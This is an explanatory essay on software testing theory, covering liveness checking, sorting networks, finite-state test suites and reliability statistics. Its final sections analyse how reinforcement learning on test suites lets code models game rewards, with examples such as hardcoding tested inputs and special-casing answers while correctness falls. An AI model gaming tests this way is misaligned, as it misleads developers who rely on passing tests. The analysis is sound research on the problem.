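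1. It tries every order of events up to a small number of steps. Beyond about 25 or 30 steps there are too many orders to try.
2. From the states it has reached, it continues with random runs of up to hundreds of thousands of steps. If a run never reaches a live state, MaceMC reports a suspected violation.
3. It starts more random runs from different points along the suspicious run, to find the step after which none of them recovers. Killian and colleagues call this step the critical transition.

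They chose the length of the random runs by experiment. In a sample from four systems, every run reached a live state within 10,000 steps, so a run that goes 80,000 steps without reaching one has very probably entered a dead state. This is evidence, not proof, but none of the violations they had reported so far had turned out to be a false alarm. They found 52 bugs in the four systems, 31 of which violated liveness properties and 21 safety properties. Three of the systems had already gone through extensive manual debugging.

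One of these bugs violated the response property that every message eventually gets an acknowledgement. A sender tried to open a connection with message 2001, gave up, and opened a new one with message 6001. The receiver acknowledged 6001, but then message 2001 arrived late. The receiver mistook 2001 for the newer connection and closed the 6001 connection. When the sender got the acknowledgement of 6001, it moved on to message 6002. From then on, the sender kept resending 6002, while the receiver ignored it and kept acknowledging 2001. The critical transition was the arrival of the acknowledgement of 6001, because until then the sender might have resent 6001 and brought the two back into agreement.

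The response property has no bad prefixes, but once this program enters a dead state, it can't produce any continuation that satisfies the property. "The program never enters a dead state" is therefore a safety property. Killian and colleagues note that programmers can rarely write it out in detail until they have found the bug.

MaceMC detects only dead states, so it would miss the fault in the two-client server, because that server can always still answer client 2 and a random run would soon include an answer. The dining philosophers, a standard example in concurrent programming, can have the same kind of fault. Philosophers sit in a circle with one fork between each pair, and each needs two forks to eat. In the version that Mudduluru and colleagues discuss, all of them can pick up their left fork, find the right one taken, put the left one down and repeat this forever. A random scheduler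 is very unlikely to keep them in step for long.

Mudduluru and colleagues therefore look for loops without recording the full state. Their tool stores a fingerprint of part of the state. When a fingerprint recurs without progress, the tool repeats the same scheduling choices many times. If the program can follow those choices each time without making progress, the tool reports a violation. This method took about twice as long on average as looking for long runs without progress, but it found more real violations and raised fewer false alarms.

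General testing tools also offer such methods. In Microsoft's Coyote and in P, a language for modelling distributed systems, the tester writes a monitor with "hot" and "cold" states. The monitor is hot while the system has work left to do, such as replacing a lost copy of some data. According to Microsoft's *Writing program specifications*, Coyote treats a run that stays hot for long enough as if it were infinite, and the user can set the threshold. A monitor for a server should follow a single request, because a busy server may always have some request pending even if it answers each one. P's documentation advises always specifying liveness as well as safety, since a model that drops every request would otherwise pass.

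Decouchant and colleagues compared loop detection with time limits on three protocols. These are their results for tests of 20 rounds:

| Protocol | Can it get stuck? | Runs reported by time limits | False alarms among these | Runs reported by loop detection | False alarms among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotStuff | no | 90.6–95.7% | 100% | 0% | none |
| 2-Phase HotStuff | yes | 46.5–78.8% | 77.9–97.6% | 2.04% | 0% |
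| Sync HotStuff (early version) | yes | 16.7–34.2% | 81.2–95.3% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

Thresholds on the number of hot rounds also worked well. They produced no false alarms on 2-Phase HotStuff, but increasing the threshold from 5 rounds to 15 cut the share of runs reported as violations from 1.92% to 0.17%, so the higher threshold missed most of the real violations.

The comparison somewhat favours loop detection and hot states, because Decouchant and colleagues already knew how these protocols get stuck. In 2-Phase HotStuff, for example, three of four computers must agree on a block. If one commits to one block, two commit to a conflicting block and the fourth stops responding, neither block can get three votes. The researchers defined a hot state as one with this kind of conflict. Testers of a new protocol wouldn't know its faults, so they would find it harder to define a hot state than to set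 a time limit.

### Whether "eventually" is worth requiring

Critics of unbounded liveness can point out that every real deadline is finite. A server satisfies "eventually" even if it takes a thousand years to answer, or if it takes n seconds to answer its nth request and so keeps getting slower. Grosen and colleagues observe that safety-critical systems nearly always have deadlines that come from physics. They mention the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes, and suggest that monitoring this rule might have saved lives. A specification for such a machine has to include the number of seconds.

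A requirement without a time limit stays valid when execution speeds change. Owicki and Lamport assume nothing about the relative speeds of processes, so a proof by their method still applies on a slower machine, provided that scheduling there is fair. The same program might miss a ten-second limit on that machine. Microsoft recommends liveness monitors where it is impossible or too cumbersome to specify exactly when progress will happen.

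Liveness requirements can also be much easier to write than safety properties. For the faulty message protocol, Killian and colleagues needed only "eventually no message is waiting for an acknowledgement". To write a corresponding safety property, they had to list every place where a message or its acknowledgement might be, and they gave up after listing six. Some liveness requirements don't depend on what the program is for. *Symbolic Liveness Analysis of Real-World Software* (2018) counts a program as live if it always eventually reads more input or stops, and describes a way to find loops in ordinary software that violate this.

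Requiring an eventual answer without setting a deadline also helps in finding faults. A request stuck in an endless loop will miss a deadline of any length, so finding one such loop is enough to show a fault, and nobody has to argue about whether the limit was too strict. But a proof that every request eventually gets an answer, which typically uses a ranking function, need not give any limit on the waiting time. Anyone who needs an answer within ten seconds still has to require that separately.

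## Sorting networks and flight software: when passing tests does confirm

A tester who sees only a program's outputs can't rule out a wrong output on the next input. But testers often know more, such as how the program is built or how much memory it has. A few passing tests can then prove that the program is correct on every input.

### Sixteen tests for every list of four numbers

A sorting network sorts a fixed number of values, each of which travels along its own wire. Comparators connect pairs of wires. The comparator (1,2) puts the smaller of two values on wire 1 and the larger on wire 2. The comparators always act in the same order, whatever the values are. *An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem* (2017) gives an example with four wires and five comparators, which sorts the list 7, 3, 9, 1 like this:

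```
7 3 9 1
3 7 9 1    (1,2) swaps 7 and 3
3 7 1 9    (3,4) swaps 9 and 1
3 7 1 9    (2,4) leaves 7 and 9 in place
1 7 3 9    (1,3) swaps 3 and 1
1 3 7 9    (2,3) swaps 7 and 3
```

There are infinitely many other lists of four numbers. According to the 0–1 principle, however, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. The proof shows that any failure would also appear on a list of zeros and ones:

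1. Suppose a network fails to sort some list. Then somewhere in its output, a number a comes before a smaller number b.
2. In the original list, replace every number that is at least a with 1, and every smaller number with 0. Run the network on this new list.
3. If a comparator receives a 0 and a 1, the 0 replaced the smaller number, so the comparator puts it on the same wire as before. If it receives two equal digits, it makes no difference which goes where.
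4. The new output is therefore the old output with the same replacements. It has a 1 in place of a, followed later by a 0 in place of b, so the network has failed to sort a list of zeros and ones.

Four wires allow 2⁴ = 16 such lists. The first two comparators sort each half of the list, which leaves nine cases:

| Input | After (1,2) and (3,4) | After (2,4) and (1,3) | After (2,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
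| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 0001, 0010 | 0001 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 0100, 1000 | 0100 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | 0101 | 0101 | 0011 |
| 0111, 1011 | 0111 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1100 | 1100 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 1101, 1110 | 1101 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |

Every output is in order, so the network sorts every list of four numbers. Without its last comparator it would fail on only four of the 16 lists, those in the fifth row.

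*Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) points out that the zero-one principle reduces the number of tests for n wires from n!, one for each order of n different numbers, to 2ⁿ. The reduction grows with the number of wires. For 16 wires, it means 65,536 tests instead of about 21 trillion.

The principle applies only to networks. This program isn't one:

```
1  read a, b, c, d
2  if a < b and b < c, print a, b, c, d and stop
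3  otherwise, apply the network and print the result
```

The condition in line 2 requires three different values, so it never holds for zeros and ones, and the program passes all 16 tests. But if the input is 2, 5, 7, 1, the program prints it unsorted. The proof fails at step 3, because replacing the numbers with zeros and ones changes which lines the program runs. What TimSort does next also depends on the results of earlier comparisons, so the principle doesn't cover it.

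A program can also have the right comparators in the right order and still compare numbers wrongly. If it compares them as text, it correctly puts 0 before 1 but also puts 10 before 9. The tester therefore needs to know that the program is a network and that its comparators work for all numbers. The tester can establish this from the code but not from the 16 outputs.

Running the 16 tests amounts to a proof with 16 cases, but only the zero-one principle needed a mathematician. Once that principle is proved, anyone can confirm that a new network sorts by running it, without understanding why it works.

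### A turnstile with a limited memory

Sometimes the tester knows only a limit on a machine's memory. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978) describes what is now called the W-method, a way to use such a limit. M. P. Vasilevskii had published it independently in 1973. The method applies to finite-state machines, whose response and next state depend only on the current state and the input.

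Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the example of a turnstile, which should behave as follows:

| State | Insert a coin | Push the bar |
|---|---|---|
| locked | no response, becomes unlocked | "locked", stays locked |
| unlocked | no response, stays unlocked | "free", becomes locked |

The tester can't see the state, only the responses. The W-method combines two sets of input sequences. A state cover C has a sequence that leads to each state of the specification, here the empty sequence and "coin". A characterization set W has sequences that tell the states apart, here just "push". If the machine may have up to k more states than the specification, the suite consists of

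```
a sequence from C, then any k + 1 or fewer inputs, then a sequence from W
```

This is the form that Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give before they extend the method to other kinds of machine, including non-deterministic ones. For k = 0, after removing tests that are only the beginning of a longer one, three remain:

| Test | Inputs | Correct responses |
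|---|---|---|
| 1 | push, push | locked, locked |
| 2 | coin, coin, push | none, none, free |
| 3 | coin, push, push | none, free, locked |

Suppose a machine with at most two states passes all three tests, starting from the same state each time. Call its starting state A and its state after one coin B. A push gets the response "locked" in A and "free" in B, so these are two different states, and the machine has no others. In test 1, the second push also gets "locked", so the first push left the machine in A. In test 2, the push gets "free", so the second coin left the machine in B. In test 3, the last push gets "locked", so the machine returned to A after it let someone through. The tester now knows what both inputs do in both states. This behavior matches the specification, so the turnstile will respond correctly to every sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

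A faulty turnstile with one extra state can pass all three tests. For example, it might jam after letting the first person through, entering a third state in which it still accepts coins but responds to every push with "locked". The sequence coin, push, coin, push reveals this fault, and it is one of the six tests that the W-method produces for k = 1.

The tester has to assume some limit. As Vaandrager and Melse explain, if the longest test has N inputs, a machine could behave correctly for N inputs and wrongly afterwards. For example, a turnstile with a counter could admit a thousand customers and then jam.

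The number of tests also grows exponentially with k. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so one extra byte could turn the turnstile's two states into 512. With k = 510, the suite would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ tests.

Vaandrager and Melse proved that W-method suites also work for machines well over the limit on states, provided every state is within k inputs of one that the state cover reaches. For the turnstile, k = 1 allows up to five states instead of three. For a model of FreeBSD's TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 allows up to 9,309 states. This helps with faults that appear soon after normal use, but not with the turnstile that counts to a thousand.

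Chow also compared the method with ordinary measures of test coverage. The test coin, coin, push, push tries both inputs in both states of the turnstile, so it has full "branch" coverage. But it would miss a turnstile that unlocks when someone pushes the locked bar, because the error occurs at the last step and affects only what happens next. Test 1 catches this fault.

Chow tried the method by hand on three designs, assuming each time that the correct version had no more states than the design. This limit came from what Chow calls human judgment. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, the method took about 400 tests and found eight errors, all of which branch coverage would also have found. For part of a process control system, 48 tests revealed a subtle error that branch coverage could miss.

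### Every 32-bit input

If a function has few enough inputs, a tester can try them all. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, did this for 13 libraries of mathematical functions such as sines and logarithms. For each function with one argument, they compared the library's result with a more precise calculation for every ordinary number in the standard 32-bit format, about 4.3 billion in all. Even Dijkstra's multiplier, which had far too many inputs to test, could do that many calculations in about a day.

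The tests confirmed that all the libraries round 32-bit square roots correctly, returning the nearest number the format can represent. Testing every input is infeasible for functions of two 32-bit numbers, which can have up to 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, and for functions of one 64-bit number. For these, Gladman and colleagues could only search for large errors. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports one such error in the Musl library. Musl's inverse hyperbolic cosine returns about 8.2 for one 64-bit number near −2.5 million, although the function is undefined below 1.

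Even an exhaustive test assumes that nothing but the argument affects the result. Some libraries run different code on different processors, and the same code can give different results on Intel and AMD hardware. The result can also depend on the rounding mode. AMD's 32-bit hyperbolic tangent is right for every input when rounding to the nearest number, but it has an error near 9.01 when rounding towards zero.

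### Test hypotheses

In 1976, William Howden had concluded, much as Kang and Kim did, that no general procedure can choose a sufficient finite set of tests for every program. Chow gives this as the reason for considering only finite-state machines. Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin later defined tests as adequate, relative to a chosen set of programs, if they distinguish a correct program from every incorrect one in the set. For the turnstile, the set was all machines with at most two states. If a tester knows that a program computes some quadratic polynomial, three inputs are enough to confirm that it computes the right one, because two different quadratics agree on at most two inputs.

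Marie-Claude Gaudel calls the tester's assumptions "test hypotheses". Under a uniformity hypothesis, a program that is correct on one input of a certain kind is correct on all inputs of that kind. Under a regularity hypothesis, a program that is correct on all inputs up to a certain size is also correct on larger ones. Testers often rely on both without mentioning them. TimSort, which crashed only on certain large arrays, shows how both can fail.

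A weaker hypothesis admits more programs and so may require more tests. If it admits every program, no finite number of tests is enough. Passing tests can confirm that a program is correct only to the extent that the tester has reason to believe the hypothesis, and that reason usually comes from the program's code or design.

### The 3/n rule

For most large programs, nobody can justify a hypothesis strong enough to confirm correctness. Testers can still estimate how often the program fails. Suppose that each run on a randomly chosen input fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p at which this falls to 5%, solve

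```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n                         since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p
```

If p were larger than 3/n, the program would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 runs. The 95% describes the method, since a program with p above the limit will pass fewer than 5% of such series of tests. It isn't the probability that this particular program is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

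The same calculation works for a program that runs continuously. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft makers face a much stricter target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, though the rule excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because even that rate implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. To support the target with 95% confidence, a tester needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

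Testing many copies at once doesn't help enough, since 10,000 copies would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also considered running the tests faster than real time. This works for a system that rarely receives an input, but flight controls process ten or more inputs a second and already use much of their computer's speed. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Assessors then have to worry more about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software judges the results correctly.

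Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than would be expected if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures happened once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal any. To prove that they are rare enough, the tester would again have to run the whole system for an impractically long time.

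Testing can support lower reliability targets. An emergency shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, so its target is a probability of failure per demand. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, a tester needs 30,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini report that the target for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was one failure in ten million demands, which would take 30 million demands without a failure.

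They also consider an observer with no prior opinion about a program's reliability. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Other evidence, such as the way the program was developed, can justify a more favourable starting opinion. But a tester who can run the program for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more must start with an opinion about as favourable as the desired conclusion.

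### What the rule assumes, and why it can't establish "never"

The 3/n rule requires the tester to draw inputs as they will occur in use. A program that is reliable for one user may fail often for another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites. The runs must also be independent. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, instead calculate the most pessimistic conclusion over a range of starting assumptions.

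The rule also assumes that nobody used these tests to choose or change the program. If a programmer corrects the program after each failure and repeats the same tests, the program will eventually pass them all, even if it still fails on most other inputs.

Even when these assumptions hold, 3/n is never zero. Suppose a routine succeeds on three million random inputs. The tester can claim that the routine fails less than once in a million calls, but at a billion calls a day, it could still fail nearly a thousand times a day. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester would almost certainly miss any one of these faults, but with 5,000 copies in use, each fault would cause about one error a year.

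The rule also applies only if every run can be judged a pass or a failure. A tester can use it to put an upper bound on how often a server takes longer than ten seconds to answer, but not on how often the server leaves a request unanswered forever.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini distinguished a limit on a program's failure rate from the probability that the program has no faults, which they call its "probability of perfection". The difference matters most for programs that are used for a long time. If assessors are justifiably 99% sure that a program has no faults, the chance that a fault ever makes it fail is at most 1%, however long it runs. If they know only that it fails less than once in a billion hours, the possible number of failures grows the longer it runs.

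## What a reward for passing tests leaves undetermined

The 3/n rule assumes that nobody used the tests to choose or change the program. Developers who train AI models to write code break this assumption on purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely in future. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this kind of training for software repairs. The team takes a past correction from the code-sharing site GitHub, restores the faulty version and lets the model try to fix it. The reward depends on whether the result passes a test suite. Before using a suite, the team checks that the faulty version fails it and the corrected version passes.

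That check shows that the suite separates two particular programs, but many other programs may still pass it. For simplicity, let the reward be 1 if a program passes the whole suite and 0 otherwise.

### Programs that earn the same reward

Suppose a program should determine whether a year is a leap year, and the suite tests 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028. At least three programs pass:

| The program outputs "yes" if the year is | Reward | Output for 2032 | Output for 2100 |
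|---|---|---|---|
| divisible by 4, but not a century year unless divisible by 400 | 1 | yes | no |
| divisible by 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2024 or 2028 | 1 | no | no |

Only the first program is right for every year. The reward depends only on the outputs for the four tested years, so any two programs that agree on those years get the same reward, even if the reward is the share of tests passed. The reward therefore can't explain why training ends with one of these programs rather than another.

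Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using rewards from automatic checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a record of every task, attempt and verdict, and of all the model's internal parameters, can't show whether the check has accepted wrong answers. The paper assumes that the check accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones, called accepted errors. Which accepted answers are correct has no effect on the training, so the record is the same whether all of them are correct or some are wrong. No monitor that uses only this record can detect accepted errors, and no adjustment based on it can be guaranteed to make them rarer without ever making correct answers rarer too.

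The guarantee would have to hold no matter which accepted answers are correct. A reviewer who knows the calendar doesn't need such a broad guarantee. Moya and colleagues show that such knowledge helps. They checked some of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust the training. In an experiment with a language model, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the fall.

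Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which compares policies. A policy gives the probability of each thing a model might do. A reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true objective. The leap-year suite is easy to hack in this sense. A model that writes the calendar rule half the time and a failing program otherwise has an average reward of ½ and is correct half the time. If it switches to always writing "2024 or 2028", its reward rises to 1 and it is never correct. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can use any mixture of behaviours, and the reward and the true objective rank policies differently, such a change always exists unless one of the two is constant.

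### How many functions pass 100 tests

A program that reads 10 bits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. If it outputs yes or no for each, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions it could compute. Each test fixes one output, so 100 different tests leave 924 outputs free. This means 2⁹²⁴ functions, or about 10²⁷⁸, pass all 100 tests, and only one of them is the intended function.

Each further test halves the number of functions that pass, but only testing all 1,024 inputs reduces that number to one. On any untested input, exactly half of the passing functions output yes. A learner that picks a passing function at random will therefore get about 462 of the 924 untested inputs right, as it would by tossing a coin.

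Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a general version of this result. If every function is equally likely to be the intended one, no learning method does better than chance on untested inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describe the case of 7-bit inputs. After 64 of the 128 inputs have been tested, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit, and a learner with no preference among them does no better than chance on the other 64.

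These results assume that the learner has no preference among functions, or that no preference would help. Actual learners have strong preferences, and people rarely want a function chosen at random.

### What a pass is worth after a search

Suppose a model writes 10,000 candidate programs, of which 1% are correct, and each of the others fails on 5% of inputs. A tester runs each program on 100 random inputs. All 100 correct programs pass. A wrong one passes with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so about 59 of the 9,900 wrong ones pass too. A program that passes is therefore correct with probability 100/159, or about 63%. With 200 tests, that probability would be 99.7%.

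Of the programs that pass all 100 tests, 37% still fail on 5% of inputs. This is above the 3% limit given by the 3/n rule, which doesn't account for how rare correct programs were before testing.

Now suppose the model sees the tests and revises each wrong candidate until it passes, for example by adding special cases for the tested inputs. The chance that a passing program is correct depends on how many of the wrong ones pass:

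| Wrong candidates that pass | Chance that a passing candidate is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.6% (fresh tests) | 63% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

In the last row, passing is no evidence that a program is correct. The calculation assumes that revising never makes a wrong program correct. In practice it sometimes does, which raises the share of correct programs, but a pass still doesn't show which ones are correct. A hundred tests not used in the search would again be informative.

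### What training selects

If the reward doesn't choose among the passing programs, the model's starting point may. Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this training. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give the policy that such training aims for. Write v(y) for the reward of a program y, and β for the strength of the penalty:

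```
target(y)  is proportional to  base(y) · exp(v(y)/β)
```

All passing programs have v = 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of failing programs also approach zero, and the target approaches the base model with the failures filtered out.

For example, suppose the base model writes the calendar rule 6% of the time, "divisible by 4" 3% of the time, "2024 or 2028" 1% of the time, and failing programs otherwise. The target gives those three programs probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the base model's first two percentages were reversed, it would end up writing the incorrect "divisible by 4" rule 60% of the time, with the same perfect reward.

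Actual training tends to exaggerate the initial differences. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) study GRPO, a common training method, without the penalty. They prove that all policies that produce only accepted answers are equally good under the reward, whether they always give the same answer or spread their attempts over many. In a simplified model of the training, they also show that the probability of the likelier of two accepted answers grows relative to the other's at each step, because the policy produces that answer more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. An answer that becomes rare may disappear entirely. With 16 attempts per step, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 1.6% of steps.

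Lochab and colleagues treat all accepted answers as correct. But their formula depends only on whether an answer is accepted, so we can infer that a wrong program that passes the tests would take probability from a correct one in the same way if it started out more likely. Their remedy, which spreads probability evenly over accepted answers, would not fix this, because a learner that spreads probability evenly over the 2⁹²⁴ passing functions does no better than chance.

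Correct programs can become rarer while the reward rises. Let p be the probability that the model's answer passes, and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%, correct answers fall from 40% to 32%. Moya and colleagues derive the conditions under which training makes q grow. One cause is that all the answers depend on the same parameters, so a change that makes correct answers more likely than failing ones may raise the probability of wrong answers that pass by even more.

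### Penalties for "never" and "eventually"

A program that violates a "never" requirement loses reward only if some test triggers the violation. If one run in a billion triggers it and training includes ten million test runs, the chance that any of them does is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the faulty program gets the same reward as a correct one. For example, if the tests were shuffled lists, the faulty TimSort would almost certainly have received the same reward as the corrected one.

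When a test reaches a violation, the penalty applies only to the program's behaviour on that test. Java's enlarged stack, for example, would have earned full reward on a suite containing the array that had caused the crash. A program that does nothing also passes any suite that checks only "never" requirements.

An "eventually" requirement is harder to reward because a test may have to end while the program is still running. The verdict is then undecided, but training requires a numeric reward. If an undecided run gets 1, an endless loop gets full reward. If it gets 0, the suite has introduced a time limit, and the model is trained to meet that limit instead of the original requirement. Training then penalizes the model for writing a correct server that answers just after the limit, but not for writing one that answers promptly during the test and stalls later. A tester who records the program's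 full state could sometimes penalize an endless loop without a time limit, by finding a repeated state, but a suite that checks only outputs can't.

Other kinds of reinforcement learning replace "eventually" more gradually, usually by discounting later rewards, so that reaching a goal at step k earns γᵏ for some γ below 1. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that this changes the objective. With γ = 0.99, a route that always reaches the goal after 100 steps earns 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A route that reaches it after 10 steps, but only half the time, earns about 0.45 on average. Given both routes, a learner that maximizes the discounted reward takes the less reliable one.

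### A theorem about unknown environments

A learner might avoid these substitutes by pursuing the temporal requirement itself. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this approach also has a limit. (LTL is linear temporal logic.) Their learner acts in an environment with finitely many states, but doesn't know how likely each action is to lead to each state. It can experiment for a number of steps and must then choose a policy.

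A guarantee would mean that, with a confidence chosen in advance, the learned policy satisfies the requirement with nearly the highest possible probability. The number of steps needed to learn the policy may depend on the desired confidence and accuracy and on the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that such a guarantee is possible in every environment if and only if the requirement is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always determines whether it is met.

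Their main example has two environments. The learner starts in state g and wants to reach state h eventually. At each step it chooses one of two actions:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | goes to h with probability p, otherwise stays at g | goes to q with probability p, otherwise stays at g |
| Action 2 | goes to q with probability p, otherwise stays at g | goes to h with probability p, otherwise stays at g |

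States h and q are dead ends. A learner is certain to end up in h if it always takes the right action, and in q if it always takes the wrong one. But until the learner first leaves g, the two environments look identical.

Suppose p is 0.0001 and the learner experiments for 1,000 steps. The chance that it ever leaves g is at most 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If it stays in g, it can only guess which environment it is in. Any policy that works well in one environment works badly in the other, because its probabilities of reaching h in the two environments add up to 1. So in at least one of them, the learner finds a good policy with probability at most 9.5% plus half of the remaining 90.5%, or about 55%.

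More generally, Yang and colleagues show that to be wrong with probability at most δ, the learner needs at least

```
N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)
```

steps. For δ = 5% and p = 0.0001, this is about 23,000. For p = 0.000001, it is about 2.3 million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number of steps chosen in advance is always enough. The same two environments also defeat the safety property "never reach q".

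Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every requirement that isn't finitary by using runs whose verdict could still change at any step. If a lock stays free for ever, the run violates "the lock eventually gets taken", but at any step a process could still take the lock. Every non-finitary requirement in temporal logic has a run like this, which repeats a loop for ever but could get the opposite verdict by leaving the loop after any number of repetitions. Yang and colleagues build two environments in which the learner goes round this loop and can leave it in two ways, one leading to satisfaction and the other to violation. Learning to satisfy the requirement is then as hard as learning to reach h.

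### Why code graded by tests is a different case

Yang and colleagues don't discuss test suites, but their theorem can be applied to them. A suite with fixed inputs and time limits always ends within a fixed number of steps, so "the program passes the suite" is a finitary property. The positive half of the theorem therefore guarantees that a learner can learn to satisfy it.

This guarantee would be of little practical use for a language model, because the number of steps it needs grows with the number of states. A model writes a program piece by piece, and each unfinished text is a separate state. With 50,000 possible pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts that are 100 pieces long. The models that do learn to pass tests can do so because they start out knowing a great deal about code.

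Even a perfect guarantee would cover only passing the suite. In the theorem, the learner pursues the right requirement but can't learn enough about its environment. A coding model trained on a suite may learn everything about its objective and still write a wrong program, because passing the suite isn't the same as meeting the requirement. The equal-reward argument describes this second problem and applies even when the environment is fully known. A developer can have both problems at once, for example when training a controller for a network whose rare failures never occur in the tests.

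### Knowing more about the environment

The theorem requires a guarantee for every environment. If the learner knows that p is at least 0.0001, 23,000 steps are enough for 95% confidence in the two-environment example, since a learner that has seen nothing by then can still guess right half the time.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) proves that a similar bound restores learnability in general. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee described above, and an MDP is the kind of environment described there.) The algorithm needs to know the recurrence time, roughly how long a run takes to settle into the behaviour it will repeat for ever. A learner that knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper limit on this time, but the limit may be far too high. In the two-environment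 example, 90% of runs settle within about 23,000 steps, while the general formula gives a limit of 18 trillion.

Palasamudram and colleagues don't need a known bound, but their guarantee is weaker. Their algorithm works in stages and guesses that the smallest probability is ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on. If the smallest probability is actually 0.0001, the guess is low enough from the 14th stage onwards. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so someone who stops the algorithm can't tell whether it has reached that stage.

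A developer can also change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a learner can get a guarantee whenever the early part of a run nearly determines its score. Discounted rewards meet this condition. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, everything after the first 917 steps changes the total by less than 0.01. "Eventually p" doesn't meet it, because the score can jump from 0 to 1 after any number of steps. A yes-or-no requirement can meet the condition only if it is finitary, because its score can't change by a small amount. A developer who replaces "eventually" with a learnable score therefore has to accept some preference for early results.

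### A preference for simple programs

The most hopeful reply to the equal-reward argument is that learners prefer simple programs, and simple programs tend to be right. Lattimore and Hutter observe that a lookup table can fit any set of results but usually predicts new ones badly. They measure a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and prove that some learners do better than chance if a simpler function is more likely to be the intended one.

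A limit on program length can even make up for a search that fits programs to the tests, because a short program has no room to store the answers to hundreds of tests. There are fewer than 2⁵¹ programs of up to 50 bits, and each one that fails on at least 5% of inputs passes m random tests with probability at most 0.95ᵐ. With 748 tests, the expected number of such programs that pass is below 0.05. So with 95% confidence, any program this short that passes them all is correct on more than 95% of inputs, however the learner found it.

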